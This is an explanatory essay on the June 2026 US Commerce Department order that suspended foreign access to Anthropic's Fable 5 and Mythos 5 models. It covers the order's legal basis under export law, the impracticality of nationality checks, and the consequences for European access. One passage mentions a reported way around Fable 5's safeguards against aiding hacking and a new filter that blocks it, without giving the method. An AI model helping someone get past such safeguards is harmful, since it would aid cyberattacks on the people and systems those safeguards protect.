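The AI Act, the GDPR and the DMA apply to American developers because their products or outputs reach people in Europe. Under an export control, the developer's own government decides which foreigners may receive a product. The US government can therefore forbid an American developer to supply a model to people in France, even if a French regulator would allow them to use it.

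Export controls are also easier to enforce. European authorities have struggled for years to collect fines from Clearview because it has no offices or assets in Europe. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, and when the US government ordered it to cut off foreigners' access to two Claude models in June 2026, it complied within hours.

### What counts as an export

The US Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A company needs a licence to send a controlled item out of the United States (an ordinary export), to send it from one foreign country to another (a re-export), or to release controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States (a deemed export).

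Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the regulation, which treats a deemed export as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in Austin shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it has exported them to India, even though the files never left Texas. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign, but a company incorporated abroad does.

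BIS normally sets controls in public rules. It can also send an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), BIS doesn't publish these letters and has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

### Nineteen days without Fable

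Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws, through its Project Glasswing programme.

On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could provide two of its models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.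 Anthropic switched off both models for all users, including Americans, and kept its older models running.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had learned of a way around some of the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with hacking. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

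In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the problem very differently, calling the bypass narrow and saying other public models could find the same security flaws. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, and the government hasn't published its own evidence. Anthropic had quarrelled with the administration earlier in the year over military uses of its models, so some observers suspected that officials were singling it out.

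Lutnick eased the order on 26 June with a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future ones and report malicious activity. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

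Fable 5 came back with a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported bypass over 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests, which then go to a weaker model. A dispute between an American company and its government therefore left programmers in Lyon with a slightly more restricted product. This is much like the Brussels effect, except that the pressure came from the US government.

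### Why a geofence couldn't satisfy the order

A perfect location check would still have failed to enforce the order, because the order depended partly on nationality. The table compares the order with a geofence that admits only people in the United States.

| User | Would the geofence let them in? | Did Anthropic need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A Brazilian tourist in Miami | Yes | Yes |
| A French engineer on a work visa in Seattle | Yes | Yes |
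| A French engineer with a green card in Seattle | Yes | No |
| A Canadian company using a server in Virginia | Yes | Yes |
| An American on holiday in Lisbon | No | Probably, because the letter also covered every foreign destination |

Internet addresses, phone numbers and payment cards don't prove citizenship. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka finds it ironic that the company's respect for privacy made the shutdown worse, because data on users' nationality would have let it cut off far fewer people.

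That is plausible for people with their own Claude accounts, though Anthropic would have needed to check passports, because users can falsely claim to be US citizens. It would have helped much less with the API. If a Boston company has built Claude into its customer-service software, Anthropic doesn't know which of the company's employees or customers are foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a business could be responsible for a deemed export if its systems automatically pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

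Mythos 5 had far fewer users, and Anthropic had vetted their organisations, so keeping it available to Americans might have been easier. But those organisations employ foreigners too. The second letter solved this by exempting them. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer, who presume that the order was the reason.

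### Did the Commerce Department have the power to do this?

The government never published the order, so lawyers had to guess its legal basis until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in certain countries will get an item.

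The regulation fits the order badly because it concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia. The order covered every foreigner, so even a nurse in Copenhagen needed a licence.

The harder question is whether using a model remotely is an export at all. When somebody in Copenhagen sends Claude a question, the model stays on a server and only the answer travels to Denmark. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things the government might be controlling:

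- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because anyone who has them can run the model. But Anthropic doesn't give its users the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect its foreign staff.
- **The answers.** The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. A recipe or a summary of a novel wouldn't.
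- **Access to the model.** This is what the order restricted, and it has the weakest support in earlier law.

Controlling answers would be close to output-based jurisdiction in reverse, since the state would be regulating outputs for leaving the country. The government would also have to specify which answers were dangerous, and Lutnick named only the models in his letter.

BIS itself had taken the view that remote use is not an export. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the bureau's website, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives evidently saw a gap too, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes as authorising controls on remote access to American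 goods, software and technology. The bill is good evidence that BIS lacked the power to control remote access, but not proof, because legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that is merely in doubt.

The government's best argument may be that access allows distillation. A foreign laboratory could train its own model on Fable 5's answers to millions of questions, which could give it some of what the weights would. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can partly reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. This comparison works for a foreigner in Seattle but is less helpful for one in Copenhagen, because sending object code abroad can still be an ordinary export.

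On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 Act. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

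No court has settled these questions. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada who had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic obeyed the order and never sued over it. Another developer that gets a similar letter will probably also obey first, because a court challenge could take months and its executives would risk prosecution if they ignored the letter in the meantime.

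### American rules since June

The United States seems to have no general rule in force on exporting AI models, though it briefly had one on paper. In January 2025 the Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains that BIS would normally have refused licences, but would have presumed approval for listed allies, including France and Germany. The June order had no such exception for allies.

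The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Biden rule, and formally removed the control on weights in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the replacement, a rule on chips that took effect on 19 November. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The rule doesn't affect a person in Paris who uses Claude. Because the licence requirement applies to chips, which are plainly exports, BIS didn't have to claim that renting a computer remotely is also an export.

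The government can also influence releases less formally. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers can show officials an advanced model up to 30 days before its release. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS could restrict the distribution of a model if its developer ignored the scheme. After Anthropic's recent loss of its best product for 19 days, other developers may feel they have little choice but to take part.

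### Limits that companies set for themselves

Developers were restricting foreign access before the government ordered them to. Some excluded customers based on their country or ownership. Others used trusted-access programmes, which offer a powerful model only to organisations the developer has vetted. GovAI lists three models from early 2026 that were offered this way: Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind.

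| Limit | Who set it | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's block on China, tightened in July 2024 | OpenAI | Where the user seemed to be |
| Claude's ban on Chinese-owned firms, September 2025 | Anthropic | Who owned the customer |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Which organisations Anthropic had chosen |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department | Nationality and place |
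| Mythos 5, 26 June 2026 | Commerce Department | A list attached to the second letter |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Membership of a small group known to the government |

A company can choose a test it can apply. OpenAI can check an internet address, and Anthropic can look up a company's owners, however imperfectly. The Commerce Department chose nationality, which is standard in export law but which Anthropic couldn't check. These tests can also give very different results for the same person. A Chinese student in Berlin could use ChatGPT under OpenAI's country list, and Anthropic's ownership rule didn't apply to him because it covered companies. The June order barred both him and his German flatmate.

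It can be hard to tell who set a limit on access, as with GPT-5.6. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released the model to what Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI described this as a short-term step and released GPT-5.6 more widely in July. As far as is known, OpenAI had received no export-control order, but it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

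### Europe's wait for Mythos

European authorities wanted Mythos because it is very good at finding security flaws, including in software that European banks and power grids use. When Anthropic launched the preview in April, most of the partners were American companies, banks and government agencies, heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports. Britain's AI Security Institute could test it, but no EU institution had access.

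OpenAI took advantage of this. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to share Mythos. A week earlier, Anthropic had declined to meet with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

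Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but the two sides negotiated for months. One question was how much Anthropic could see of EU systems when European bodies used the model. The June order interrupted the talks, and afterwards approved American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over access for its other partners at home and abroad. A European company in the programme therefore had to wait for officials in Washington even after the export controls had ended.

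The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, 76 days after the first American organisations had got it back. ENISA didn't have the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither did the British institute, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then Project Glasswing had about 200 members, including NATO. ENISA and the Commission are working on a plan for European access to advanced models and a secure platform for testing them, which they want to have ready by the end of 2026.

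The US government was responsible for only part of this delay. Anthropic had left EU institutions out in April, before any export control, and ENISA had its own conditions to negotiate. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA also had two OpenAI models by September. One was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest. American security policy alone doesn't easily explain why OpenAI could share its newest model when Anthropic didn't.

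### Is Washington now a bigger obstacle than Brussels?

GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access to frontier AI more than regulation does. That is a reasonable guess for models with unusual hacking abilities. Anthropic's caution and the Commerce Department's controls both kept Mythos from some users, while European regulators, as far as is known, didn't block anyone's access.

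The Fable outage is weaker evidence than it looks. GovAI measures European delays against the American release, so Fable 5 was not late by that measure, because Americans also lost access and regained it on the same day as Europeans. Mythos 5 did have a 76-day gap, slightly longer than the 71 days Europeans waited for the Claude 3 Opus web app in 2024. But anyone with a browser could have used that app, while Mythos was meant for only a few hundred organisations.

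For most Europeans, the EU's own rules still seem to matter more. In the second half of 2026, individual subscribers waited two to three months for OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, probably because of data-protection law. Apple was still withholding Siri AI from iPhones because of the DMA. None of these is a frontier model, and GovAI's claim is harder to dispute if it covers only the models themselves, because no developer clearly withheld a public frontier model from the EU because of regulation in 2026.

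American orders can also cut customers off from a model they already use, whereas a postponed European launch leaves them with whatever they were using before. A software company in Munich that moved its product to Fable 5 on 10 June lost the model two days later, with no warning and no idea when it would return. After one such episode, a careful business would keep a second supplier.

A future order could be worse for Europeans because developers may be better able to block only foreigners. In June, Anthropic had to cut off Americans along with everyone else, which deprived American companies of a leading model and gave the government good reason to settle quickly. If Anthropic starts checking nationality, officials could keep foreigners out for months without affecting American customers.
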